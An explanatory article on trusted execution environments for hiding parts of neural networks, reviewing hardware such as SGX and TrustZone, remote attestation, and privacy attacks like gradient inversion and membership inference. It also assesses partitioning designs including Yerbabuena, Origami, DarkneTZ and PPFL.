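# Trusted execution environments for hiding parts of a model in federated and edge learning, and their limits

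## What is a trusted execution environment, and why put only part of a model in one?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read or change. A program inside a TEE is called an enclave. Everything else on the device, including the operating system and usually the graphics processor (GPU), is called the normal world. Phone makers use TEEs to guard payment keys and fingerprints, and cloud companies rent them to customers who do not want the cloud's administrators to see their data.

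Since the late 2010s, researchers have also run neural networks in trusted execution environments (TEEs). A TEE is often too small or too slow for the whole network, so they put a few layers inside and run the rest outside it, in the normal world. This division is called a model partition, and running the outside part on a faster, untrusted GPU is called offloading. How much a partition protects depends on which layers are inside and which attackers the designer wants to keep out. Papers in the field use the same terms but differ in the attackers they consider.

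### How the hardware shuts out the operating system

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read the memory of every program it runs. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which reached consumer processors in 2015, prevent this for one region of memory. As Costan and Devadas describe in *Intel SGX Explained*, the processor sets the region aside and blocks every access that does not come from enclave code, including access by the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer) and devices attached to the system bus. The operating system still assigns 4-kilobyte pages of protected memory to each enclave and copies the initial code into them. When an interrupt arrives, the processor saves the enclave's state inside the enclave and fills its registers with dummy values before returning control to the operating system.

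Access rules would not stop someone who taps the memory chips, so the processor also encrypts data on the way out to main memory. The data stay readable inside the processor package. In Intel's newer design, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), each protected virtual machine has its own key, which only the processor holds (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023, *Intel TDX Demystified*). The processor can also detect tampering when it loads the data back. TDX does not prevent the host from switching the protected machine off, and Intel's threat model explicitly excludes side channels, which leak information through timing, memory accesses, power or other effects of a computation.

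An enclave loses its memory when it stops. To preserve its state, it can use sealing, which encrypts the state and stores the ciphertext on an ordinary disk. Only an enclave running the same program can decrypt it, but the host can still give the enclave an old copy. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, treat this rollback problem as a serious obstacle for training, where state has to carry over from one round to the next.

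### Remote attestation

A distant user needs some way to tell an enclave from an ordinary program. Remote attestation supplies it, in the form of a signed hardware report that tells a distant party which code an enclave is running. The order of events matters here. Because the untrusted operating system loads the enclave's initial contents, it has seen all of them, and no secret can be among them. Secrets have to arrive afterwards. Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues (2022), in *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified*, set out the sequence for SGX:

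1. While the operating system copies the enclave's pages into protected memory, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of them, called the measurement. Any change to the code gives a different hash.
2. The distant party sends a fresh random number, so that the host cannot replay an old answer. The enclave responds with a report that contains the measurement and a newly made public key. A special enclave supplied by Intel checks the report and signs it with a key rooted in the hardware.
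3. The distant party, or a service acting for it, verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expects to find.
4. If they match, the two sides use the public key to set up an encrypted channel, and the distant party sends its data, or the keys that decrypt them.

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, gives the roles in attestation standard names. The device is the attester, whoever checks the report is the verifier, and whoever acts on the result is the relying party. In one use case, a manufacturer ships devices with an encrypted machine learning model and releases the key only to a device that passes attestation. The attacker may be the customer who bought the device.

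Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is free of bugs, and attestation is reliable only as long as nobody extracts the signing key.

### Processes, worlds and virtual machines

SGX isolates part of a single program in an enclave. Enclave code cannot make system calls, so a developer has to split the application in two, which keeps the amount of trusted code small. In Costan and Devadas's example, a cloud service that processes medical images keeps only the decryption, the image algorithm and the re-encryption inside the enclave, while the code that receives and stores the uploads runs outside.

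Arm's TrustZone, the usual TEE on phones, splits the whole processor into two states, a secure world and a normal world. A small piece of software called the secure monitor switches between them. A device has one secure world, which runs its own minimal operating system, such as the open-source OP-TEE. The version of TrustZone in phone processors has no built-in remote attestation, which is a problem for anyone who wants to coordinate training across thousands of phones. Ménétrey and colleagues review several attestation protocols that researchers have added, all of which need a hardware secret, a source of randomness and a secure start-up process on the chip. *PPFL* (Mo, Haddadi and colleagues, 2021), a system for training across phones, assumes that the server and phone already have a secure way to establish trust.

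A confidential virtual machine, such as one built with Intel TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, protects an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. AMD's first version encrypted memory, and its second also protected the processor's registers. SEV-SNP added integrity protection, which prevents the hypervisor from corrupting, replaying or remapping the guest's memory. Existing software runs with little or no change, but the trusted code includes a full operating system.

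Attestation also covers less than a customer might expect. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a review of commercial offerings, that SEV-SNP's launch measurement typically includes only the virtual firmware. Measuring the operating system and file system takes extra steps. They also found that every major cloud provider keeps control of critical parts of the trusted software, even though the hardware is supposed to exclude the provider.

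### Layers, gradients and federated averaging

A neural network is a chain of layers. Layer $\ell$ takes a vector $h_{\ell-1}$ from the layer before it and computes

$$h_\ell = \sigma(W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell),$$

where $W_\ell$ holds the layer's weights, $b_\ell$ its biases, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The input is $h_0$ and the last output is the prediction. Running the chain from one end to the other is the forward pass, and each vector that one layer hands to the next is an intermediate representation. Using a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes only a forward pass.

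Training adds a backward pass. A loss function $L$ measures how far the prediction lies from the right answer. The computation then runs from the last layer back to the first to find the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight. The weights, written together as $\theta$, move a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L,$$

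with $\eta$ the size of the step. The backward pass reuses the intermediate representations of every example in the batch, the group of examples that the network handles together. Memory therefore has to hold all of them as well as the gradients, and training needs far more of it than inference.

Federated learning spreads this work over many devices, which keep their data and send model updates to a server that averages them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the approach at Google. In one round of their method, federated averaging, the server sends the current global model $w_t$ to a selection of devices. Device $k$ runs several training steps on its own $n_k$ examples and returns its new weights $w^k_{t+1}$. The server then computes

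$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1},$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples on the selected devices, and the next round begins. Averaging whole models after several local steps cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 against a baseline in which devices synchronise after every step. That baseline, in which each device returns the gradient of a single batch, goes by the name FedSGD. It leaks more readily.

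### What attackers can recover, and from which layers

The raw data never leave the device, but the updates carry traces of them. A server that subtracts the global model it sent from the model it got back is left with the sum of the device's gradient steps. A data reconstruction attack recovers training examples from such gradients or updates, and it works best on the first layers. A little algebra shows why. Suppose the first layer is fully connected, meaning that every neuron in it receives the whole input $x$, and suppose it uses ReLU. For neuron $j$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is $c_j x$, where $c_j$ is a single number, and the gradient with respect to the bias is $c_j$ itself. Dividing one by the other gives

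$$\frac{\nabla_{w_j} L}{\nabla_{b_j} L} = \frac{c_j\, x}{c_j} = x,$$

which is the training example, exactly.

In a batch, the contributions of different examples add up, so the division gives a blend unless only one example activates the neuron. For years this made large batches look fairly safe, and in 2021 Mo and colleagues described reconstruction as effective for batches of fewer than eight. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) presents an attack that works on much larger batches. It recovers the examples that are the only ones to activate some neuron, then subtracts their contribution from the gradient. Other examples are then the only ones left at some neuron, and the process repeats. A server that only observed honest training recovered 94 to 100% of ImageNet photo batches of up to 128 images.

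*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a 2025 survey, reports the contrary argument that large batches and repeated local steps blur reconstructions. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) examines attacks that search for an input whose gradient matches the observed one. It finds image reconstruction improbable on modern image classifiers and object detectors in performance-optimized configurations, even with a batch of one image. This is compatible with Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's result, because they attack FedSGD on networks with a fully connected first layer and use algebra instead of search. The risk seems to depend heavily on architecture and training protocol, and batch size alone is a poor guide to it. The risk also extends beyond images, since *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*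 (2026) cites attacks that expose text from the gradients of language models.

A property inference attack uses model updates to learn only a private attribute of the training data, such as whether the people in a set of photographs wear glasses. The attacker computes gradients on their own examples with and without the property, then trains a classifier to distinguish the two sets of gradients. Such properties remain fairly easy to detect after updates are averaged, so other clients can run the attack on successive global models without seeing any individual update.

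A membership inference attack tests whether a given example was in the training data. It needs only the finished model, not the training updates. The signal is mainly in the last layer and the outputs, since models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, and an enclave does little to stop leakage through the outputs. In their survey *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022) argue that seeing the model's weights (white-box access) adds little to this attack over seeing only its answers to queries (black-box access). Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, did find a white-box advantage, but they compared it with a baseline in which the enclave returns only a label, without confidence scores.

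Model stealing is a different sort of attack because it targets the model itself. The attacker builds a copy from the model's answers, its exposed weights, or both, and weights from any layer can help. Zhang and colleagues say a black-box attack usually takes tens of thousands of queries to produce an inaccurate copy. An attacker with white-box access needs hardly any queries.

### Three goals that papers often run together

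A hospital that sends scans to a cloud classifier may want to hide them from whoever controls the server, whether that is the provider, its administrators, or an intruder who has taken over the operating system. Without protection, this untrusted party sees the scan, every intermediate representation and the prediction. The enclave runs on the provider's machine, and the hospital checks the attestation. The weights may need no protection, because the provider often owns the model.

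Federated learning aims to keep each client's training data secret from the server's owner and from other clients. The server's owner receives each client's update separately. Other clients see only averaged models, but they get a new one every round and can compare them. Mo and colleagues treat both parties as honest-but-curious, meaning that they follow the protocol but extract whatever they can, and assume each party has full administrative control over its own machines. Takagi and Hasegawa allow for a server that departs from the protocol and fills a round with fake clients. A phone's enclave hides the model, rather than the phone's own data, from the phone's owner, because the model carries traces of everyone else's data.

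A developer may also want to hide a model's weights from the device owner. In this case, the owner is the adversary, and the relying party is the company that supplied the model. The owner can query the model and read everything in the normal world, including the weights of every exposed layer and whatever passes between those layers and the enclave. The owner also supplies the input, so it isn't secret. The developer hopes to reduce a white-box attacker to a black-box one. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat running the whole model in the enclave and returning only labels as the best protection any partition could offer. If the training data were private, the developer may also be concerned about membership inference.

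A partition that serves one of these goals can fail another completely. For example, running the first few layers in an enclave on a cloud server might hide a scan from the provider, but the same split on a phone exposes most of the weights to the phone's owner.

### Why only part of the model goes inside

The simplest design puts the whole network in the enclave. Researchers have done this with small models, but enclaves ran out of memory with larger ones. The table gives the limits that Mo and colleagues and Ménétrey and colleagues report.

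| Hardware | What it isolates | Protected memory |
|---|---|---|
| SGX, consumer processors (2015) | Part of a program | 128 MB, of which about 93.5 MB is usable |
| SGX, server processors (2021) | Part of a program | Up to 512 GB |
| TrustZone | One secure world per device | Typically 16 to 64 MiB |
| AMD SEV family | A virtual machine | Up to the machine's available memory |

The HiKey 960, a development board with phone-class hardware, has 16 MiB, the low end of the TrustZone range. This is enough for about four million weights at the usual four bytes each. A single fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has nearly 17 million weights, which take up 64 MiB, and training it requires another 64 MiB for the gradients. When space runs short, SGX can encrypt pages and move them to ordinary memory, but this slows the computation badly.

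These secure areas are small partly by design. Engineers call the hardware and software that a system's security depends on its trusted computing base, and they try to keep it small because a flaw anywhere in it can expose everything the enclave holds. On a phone, the secure world has more privilege than the normal operating system, so a flaw there endangers the whole device, and manufacturers restrict what outside developers may run in it. TrustZone sets no upper limit on secure memory, but Mo and colleagues call large secure areas bad practice, arguing that they have been shown to enlarge the attack surface. This argument is stronger for code than for data, since a gigabyte of weights adds no instructions for an attacker to exploit. However, running a network there also requires large mathematical libraries.

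The early version of SGX also limited how much of a model could fit in protected memory, because it stored verification codes for that memory to detect tampering and the replay of old contents. The server version raised the limit to 512 GB by dropping those protections against physical attack.

On servers, the main obstacle is now speed rather than memory. Zhang and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 50 times for a whole model in an enclave, and most GPUs have no TEE, though some newer ones do. *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning* (Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues) describes how Nvidia's Hopper generation connects a protected region of GPU memory to a confidential virtual machine over an encrypted link. Phones still lack both the necessary enclave memory and a protected GPU.

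Designers can work within these limits by shrinking the batch, running only inference, or loading one layer at a time into the enclave and clearing it before the next. The most common choice is to keep a fixed block of layers inside. According to the survey by Mo and colleagues, which layers to choose depends on the attack. The first layers go inside to protect the original data, because intermediate representations near the input still resemble that data, while the last layers go inside to hide whether a particular record was used in training.

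## How does Yerbabuena's ternary partitioning hide a user's input from the cloud?

Yerbabuena classifies images on a rented cloud server while keeping the images secret from whoever controls the server. *YerbaBuena* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2018), later retitled *Confidential Inference via Ternary Model Partitioning*, describes the design, which uses Intel SGX. The customer owns a trained classifier and wants to run it in the cloud. The attacker may be one of the cloud's own administrators or an intruder who has exploited an unpatched flaw. Either can read the machine's files and take snapshots of its memory, but can't break into the processor itself. Gu and colleagues assume that the model's weights did not leak during training and that the users' devices and keys are safe.

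### Where a picture leaks

Gu and colleagues look for the leaks by following a photograph of a moving car's dashboard through a classifier. Anyone who opens the file can read the speed, 53 miles an hour, on the display, recognise a Tesla from the emblem on the steering wheel, and see from the map that the driver is heading east through the Yerba Buena Tunnel, between San Francisco and Oakland. (The system is presumably named after the tunnel.) The file's metadata may also include the date and GPS coordinates.

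The intermediate representations also leak information about the input. Image classifiers of this kind consist mainly of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that can be displayed as an image. The first few layers respond to edges, corners and contours, and their maps still look like the photograph. Deeper maps are unrecognizable to people but still hold information about the picture, which an attacker who has the weights of the preceding layers can extract. The attacker can search for a picture that produces the same maps, or work out which neurons respond to, say, a steering wheel and then check whether those neurons are active for the next picture.

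Even the classifier's output reveals something about the input. Its top five guesses for the photograph are racer, beach wagon, limousine, sports car and cab, so someone who sees only these labels can tell that it shows a vehicle.

### One request, from encrypted picture to encrypted answer

Ternary partitioning divides the model into a FrontNet, a BackNet and a table of class labels. The FrontNet is the first few layers and runs inside the enclave. The BackNet is the remaining layers and runs in the normal world, where it can use a GPU. The label table, which maps positions in the model's output to names such as "limousine", stays in the enclave.

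The customer divides the model on their own computer, encrypts the FrontNet and the labels, and uploads them together with the unencrypted BackNet. The server starts an enclave and loads the encrypted parts into it. After checking the enclave by remote attestation, the customer sends the decryption keys over an encrypted connection that ends inside it. A request then goes as follows:

1. The user encrypts a picture with a method called AES-GCM and uploads it.
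2. Code in the enclave checks that the ciphertext is genuine, decrypts the picture and runs the FrontNet on it.
3. The enclave hands the resulting intermediate representation, unencrypted, to the normal world.
4. The BackNet turns it into a list of probabilities, one for each class, and the server picks out the highest few.
5. Code in the enclave looks up the names of those classes, encrypts them with the user's key and sends them back.

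Encrypting the network connection does not hide the data exposed in step 3 from the server, because the BackNet has to work on unencrypted numbers. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) makes the same point about systems that split a network between a device and the cloud. The server's operator also sees the probabilities from step 4. They can tell that class 412 has the highest probability and that two pictures received the same answer, but they can't tell what class 412 is unless they know the order of the classes. They can look up the names if the model keeps the published order of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

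The check in step 2 stops an attacker from querying the FrontNet as a black box. AES-GCM, a form of authenticated encryption, produces a short tag along with the ciphertext. The tag depends on both the message and the secret key, so nobody without the key can make a ciphertext with a valid tag. If the enclave accepted any picture, the server's operator could submit thousands of their own, record the representation of each, and train a second network on these pairs to turn representations back into pictures. With the check, the operator can still replay intercepted ciphertexts, but this only yields representations of pictures they have never seen. The check also blocks attempts to copy the FrontNet by querying it.

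This protection depends on the key holders being honest. On a service open to the public, a cloud administrator could sign up as an ordinary user and receive valid keys.

The prototype also leaves out attestation, though the design includes it and a finished system could add it. Gu and colleagues skipped it because of Intel's licensing procedure for enclave code. The prototype opens the encrypted connection directly, so a user can't confirm that the keys are going to an enclave. Side channels are outside the threat model. Gu and colleagues expect the processor to be patched against known attacks such as Foreshadow, and expect developers to have checked the enclave code for leaks.

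### Choosing the cut

The number of layers in the FrontNet depends on how deep into the network the feature maps still resemble the input picture. Gu and colleagues measure this with a second classifier, which they call an oracle. If a feature map still shows what is in the picture, the oracle should classify the map and the picture alike.

The customer runs a test picture $x$ through the model and turns every feature map at layer $i$ into an image. The oracle then assigns class probabilities to the picture and to each of these images. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a second set of probabilities $q$ lies from a first set $p$:

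$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

It is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. Write $p$ for the oracle's probabilities on the picture, $q_{ij}$ for its probabilities on map $j$ of layer $i$, and $u$ for a uniform guess that gives every class the same chance. The score of layer $i$ is

$$\delta_i = \frac{\min_j D(p \,\|\, q_{ij})}{D(p \,\|\, u)}.$$

The numerator uses the map that comes closest to the picture, and the denominator represents an attacker who has seen nothing. A score below 1 means that at least one map brings the oracle closer to the right answer than a blind guess would. The customer may cut at layer $i$ only if the score exceeds 1 at that layer and every later one.

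For example, an oracle with four classes might give the picture the probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The divergence from a uniform guess is $0.7 \ln 2.8 + 0.3 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.446$. If the oracle gives the closest map at an early layer (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), the divergence is $0.7 \ln 1.75 + 0.3 \ln 0.5 \approx 0.184$. The score is about 0.41, and the layer fails because the oracle still assigns the right class the highest probability, though lower than before. If the closest map at a deeper layer gets (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), the divergence is about 1.03 and the score is about 2.3, so the layer passes.

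Gu and colleagues applied the rule to three ImageNet classifiers, with a DenseNet, an accurate and very deep network, as the oracle.

| Network | Layers | Cut after layer | Share of computation in the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet Reference | 17 | 4 | 20.88% |
| Extraction | 28 | 3 | 10.9% |
| DenseNet | 306 | 21 | 30.3% |

The requirement that every later layer also pass matters for the Darknet Reference Model. Layer 1 would have passed on its own, because its closest map has a divergence of 3.08, compared with 3.00 for a uniform guess.

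The scores vary much more in DenseNet. Its layers form four blocks, and within a block each layer receives the output of all the layers before it through shortcuts called skip connections, which carry early, picture-like maps forward. A layer that gathers these earlier maps follows every two convolutional layers, and the divergence drops there. It falls from 5.24 at layer 4 to 2.27 at layer 5, which lowers the score from about 1.7 to about 0.8. If the cut were at layer 4, the picture would be hidden there but visible again at layer 5. No skip connection runs from one block to the next, so the rule places the cut at layer 21, the end of the first block.

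Some networks need their output protected as well as their input. An autoencoder, for example, learns to reproduce its input, so its output is just as sensitive. Gu and colleagues suggest putting its first and last layers in the enclave and leaving only the middle layers outside.

### What a passing score means

A score above 1 means that the oracle no longer recognises the picture in any single feature map, but the maps may still contain the picture's information. If someone shuffled a photograph's pixels by a fixed rule, the oracle would very likely treat the result as noise, yet anyone who knew the rule could restore the photograph exactly. Similarly, in the four-class example, the oracle gives the right class an unusually low probability for the deeper map. If pictures of that class always had this effect, the low value would identify them.

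The rule also tests each map separately, although the attacker gets all of them together. Its result depends on how confident the oracle is about the original picture, because the denominator, $D(p \,\|\, u)$, shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches a uniform guess. Suppose the oracle assigns the picture probabilities of (0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24), which makes the denominator about 0.0023. The map with probabilities (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which failed before, now scores about 13 and passes easily, even though the oracle gives the right class a higher probability for the map than for the picture. An oracle trained on everyday photographs might well be this unsure about a medical scan.

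Gu and colleagues use the score to keep recognisable feature maps inside the enclave. They also rely on the secrecy of the FrontNet's weights to protect whatever information about the input remains in the deeper maps.

Work on language models gives the clearest evidence that depth alone doesn't erase an input. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a proof that different texts produce different intermediate representations in a transformer, the usual architecture for these models. An attacker who has all the weights can use an algorithm called SipIt to recover the exact text from these representations, in time proportional to the text's length. An attack that had to learn the mapping from examples did less well in the same paper's test, recovering about 44% of tokens (words or parts of words) after three layers and about 35% after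 eight. The test set had only 221 samples and results varied by 10% between runs, so the difference between the two depths may not be real. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) reports that a much simpler attack than earlier ones matches the best accuracy so far in recovering users' prompts.

### Testing the cut with an attack

A more direct way to choose the cut is to attack each layer and see where the attack stops working. *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments* (Narra, Lin and colleagues, 2019) does this for a system called Origami. In the layers before the cut, the enclave masks the data with secret random values and sends the masked data to a GPU for the heavy multiplications. The enclave then removes the effect of the mask and applies the non-linear function itself. From the cut onward, the GPU does all the computation without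 protection. Origami ran VGG-19, a standard image classifier, about 15 times faster than an SGX enclave alone.

The attacker in this test is stronger than Yerbabuena's in one respect, because Narra and colleagues assume that the attacker can pay for the service and send it unlimited pictures. Authenticated encryption therefore does not stop the attack. The attack uses a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. One learns to reconstruct the original picture from the feature maps, and the other learns to tell the reconstructions from real pictures. Narra and colleagues trained a separate GAN for each layer of VGG-16, on ImageNet pictures, and compared the reconstructions with the originals using structural similarity (SSIM), where 0 means no resemblance and 1 means identical.

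The GAN reconstructed pictures well from layers 1 and 2, failed at layer 3, and then succeeded again at layer 4. Past layer 7, similarity stayed below 0.2. Narra and colleagues put the cut after layer 6, which encloses four convolutional layers and two pooling layers (these shrink the maps). They explain the failure at layer 3 by saying that the pooling layer there loses the spatial relationships in the picture and the next layer recovers them. But layer 4 is computed only from layer 3's output, so every detail in its maps must already have been present at layer 3, in a form the GAN could not use. The failure at layer 3 was therefore a limit of the attack. Narra and colleagues also test the two layers after any proposed cut to deal with this problem, but that does not protect against a better attack on the same layer.

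Rajasekar, Loh and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy preserving layer partitioning for Deep Neural Network models*, did the same for three networks, using a similarity threshold of 0.2. They cut VGG-16 after the eighth convolutional layer, twice as deep as in Origami, even though they trained their GAN on only 1,000 images. For ResNet-50, the cut left 40 of the 49 convolutional layers inside the enclave and saved only about 10% of the running time. For EfficientNetB0, similarity rose slightly again beyond the chosen cut and hovered around 0.2.

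The right cut also depends on the data. When Rajasekar and colleagues tried ResNet-50 on records of network attacks converted into images, the cut moved from the fourth of five possible points to the third. A customer who uses a published cut for the same model could leave too much of it outside the enclave.

### When the attacker knows the FrontNet

Yerbabuena's security analysis is most convincing when the attacker has neither the FrontNet's weights nor a way to query it. Gu and colleagues review two published reconstruction methods and show that each needs either the weights or query access, but they ran no reconstruction attack of their own.

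Attackers with the weights can treat reconstruction as a search. If $\Phi$ is the FrontNet and $h$ the representation they have observed, they look for

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; d\big(\Phi(x),\, h\big) + \lambda R(x),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two representations, $R$ penalises images that look unnatural and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. They start from a random image, run it through $\Phi$, and adjust it until its representation matches $h$.

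A company can realistically keep the weights secret if it trains the model from scratch. But many developers take the early layers from a public model and leave them frozen, so encrypting the FrontNet hides weights that an attacker can download. If the developer retrained those layers on private data, the attacker would have only an approximation of the weights. *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (2025) assumes as a worst case that the attacker has the front layers' weights, which is a sensible way to test such a defence.

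Attacks that use known weights to reconstruct inputs have improved a great deal since 2018. Dong, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*, split a network into shallow blocks, inverted them one at a time, and recovered inputs with high fidelity even after the inputs had passed through tens of layers. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, say that earlier attacks worked only on shallow networks and 64-by-64-pixel images. Their attack handles deeper networks and higher resolutions by adjusting the internal features of an image generator, block by block, until the output matches.

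*DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to steer the search towards realistic pictures. Its targets include CLIP, a public image encoder that developers often build into other systems. Reconstructions from the last of the twelve transformer layers in one version of CLIP still scored 0.67 on a multi-scale version of SSIM, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. Reconstructions from the fourth of five blocks in CLIP's ResNet-50 version scored 0.79. Rajasekar and colleagues had judged roughly the same depth of an ordinary ResNet-50 to be safe. The main difference is that Lei and colleagues had the weights, although the two studies also used slightly different measures and networks with different training.

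These reconstructions depend heavily on the generator. When Lei and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with a model trained only on bedroom pictures, the score after the twelfth layer fell from 0.67 to 0.40. Some of the fine detail in the better reconstructions may therefore be plausible but invented, which matters more if the secret is a number plate than if it is the general scene. The tests also covered only ten images from each of three collections.

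Transformers divide a picture into patches, so the enclave could partly protect the input, with little computation, by shuffling the patches before releasing them. Classification would still work. Lei and colleagues trained a classifier to predict where each patch belonged, and it was right 21% of the time. The reconstructions got worse, but some still showed key features of the original.

Keeping the front layers' weights secret and blocking queries to them does not rule out reconstruction. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, credits He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, with the first systematic study of attacks on split networks. One of their attacks works without the front layers' weights or query access. The attacker builds a substitute for the front layers, learns to invert it, and applies that inversion to the real intermediate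 output. *Ensembler* (2024), which proposes a defence, assumes an attacker in much the same position as Yerbabuena's, who holds the later layers and sees the intermediate output but can't query the front. This attacker also has a good idea of the network's architecture. Using a substitute is harder than using the real weights, because any error in the substitute carries over into the reconstructed pictures. Gu and colleagues do not consider this kind of attack in their security analysis.

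### Split Inference and CalTrain

Wang and Habib's *Protect Data Confidentiality for On-device Machine Learning through Split Inference* applies the same idea on the user's own device. Its design, Split Inference, is meant to protect an app's data from the model that processes it, in case the model is malicious or compromised. The first and last layers run in two separate enclaves, and the layers between them run outside the enclaves. If an attacker breaks into one enclave, the other remains protected. A third enclave verifies the other two by attestation for the app and relays the messages the app uses to agree on a separate key with each. Yerbabuena leaves the final probabilities visible and hides only their class names, whereas Split Inference computes the probabilities inside the output enclave.

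The input side is much weaker. The Input Enclave holds a single convolutional layer, which computes

$$O = \phi(I \circ k + b)$$

from the picture $I$, with $k$ the filters, $b$ the biases, $\circ$ the convolution and $\phi$ a non-linear function. Wang and Habib argue that an attacker who does not know $\phi$, $k$ and $b$ cannot accurately recover $I$ from $O$. But an attacker may not need to recover it. The output of a first convolutional layer is a stack of filtered copies of the picture, and anyone can look at them. In the Extraction Model, Gu and colleagues could still make out private details in the maps from layers 1 and 2. Wang and Habib suggest combining their design with existing defences against reconstruction, but they tested neither the defences nor an attack. They built a prototype for MobileNet, a small image classifier, and measured its speed on emulated hardware, where inference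 took between 1.7 and 5.3 times as long as without enclaves.

*Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (2018) extends the FrontNet and BackNet split from inference to training. The enclave holds the training data as well as the FrontNet. Because the weights change during training, a cut that hides the pictures at the start may reveal them later, so CalTrain keeps reassessing the cut and can move it. Like Yerbabuena, it relies on the FrontNet staying secret.

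## How do Mo and Haddadi's designs protect federated training?

Yerbabuena and CalTrain keep the first layers in a server's enclave to hide pictures from the cloud. Fan Mo and Hamed Haddadi, then at Imperial College London, worked on training across phones, where the enclave has to hide the model from the phone's owner. Their designs changed between 2019 and 2021. An early sketch left open which layers to shield, DarkneTZ shielded the last few, and PPFL shielded each layer in turn while the phones trained it.

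### The 2019 sketch

In a short conference abstract, *Efficient and Private Federated Learning using TEE*, Mo and Haddadi (2019) proposed splitting a network into a part that runs in TrustZone and a part that runs in the normal world. They also proposed two protections that DarkneTZ and PPFL later left out. Data-oblivious operations inside the enclave would access dummy memory addresses, so that someone watching the memory traffic couldn't tell which values the program was using. The enclave would also add random noise to the parameters it passed to the normal world, following differential privacy, a method that limits how much any single training example can change what an observer sees.

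Mo and Haddadi tried the split on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, with two small image classifiers. The total computing resources used did not rise significantly as more layers moved into TrustZone. They ran no attacks, and the board could not have withstood a serious attack. VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues, who were exploring similar partitions at the same time, point out in *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019) that the Raspberry Pi 3 lacks the controller that separates secure memory from normal memory, so prototypes on it can measure the resources a partition uses but don't isolate anything.

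### DarkneTZ and the last layers

In *DarkneTZ*, Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) consider a phone that receives a model a developer has already trained on private data. The attacker controls the phone's operating system and wants to know whether a given record was in that data. The last layers reveal the most about membership, so DarkneTZ puts them in the enclave, whereas Yerbabuena puts the first layers there.

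To classify a picture, the normal world runs layers 1 to $\ell$ and copies the intermediate representation into the enclave through a shared memory buffer. The enclave has already decrypted the remaining layers with a key from its secure storage. It runs them, normalises the output and returns the prediction.

The phone can also fine-tune the model on its owner's data. The enclave then receives the correct label, computes the loss and works backwards through its own layers. It passes the normal world an error signal, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output of layer $\ell$. The normal world needs this signal to update layers 1 to $\ell$.

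Mo and colleagues tested the partition with a strong white-box membership attack. The attacker knows half of the training set and trains a classifier on each layer's output, the gradients, the loss and the final prediction that the model produces for members and non-members. Precision is the share of records the attacker labels as members that were in the training set, and 50% is equivalent to guessing.

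| Pictures | Network | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | Attack precision, no enclave | Attack precision, DarkneTZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 97.0% | 43.9% | 84.7% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-7 | 83.8% | 62.7% | 71.5% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 99.6% | 72.4% | 88.3% | 50.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | AlexNet | 40.3% | 31.5% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-7 | 57.1% | 48.6% | 54.2% | 50.8% |
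| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet | 62.1% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 50.2% |

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, hiding only the last layer reduced the attack's precision to about 50%, while hiding the first layers made little difference. The Tiny ImageNet results are much weaker evidence about the defence. Those networks had memorised their training pictures much less thoroughly, so the attack barely beat guessing even before any layers were hidden.

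The attack's precision also fell to about 50% when the enclave shielded only the output and still returned confidence scores for every class. This result may overstate the protection, because an attacker who knows a picture's correct class can compute the loss as the negative logarithm of that class's score, and an unusually low loss is a standard sign that the picture was in the training data. The attack in the test may not have been adapted to the defence.

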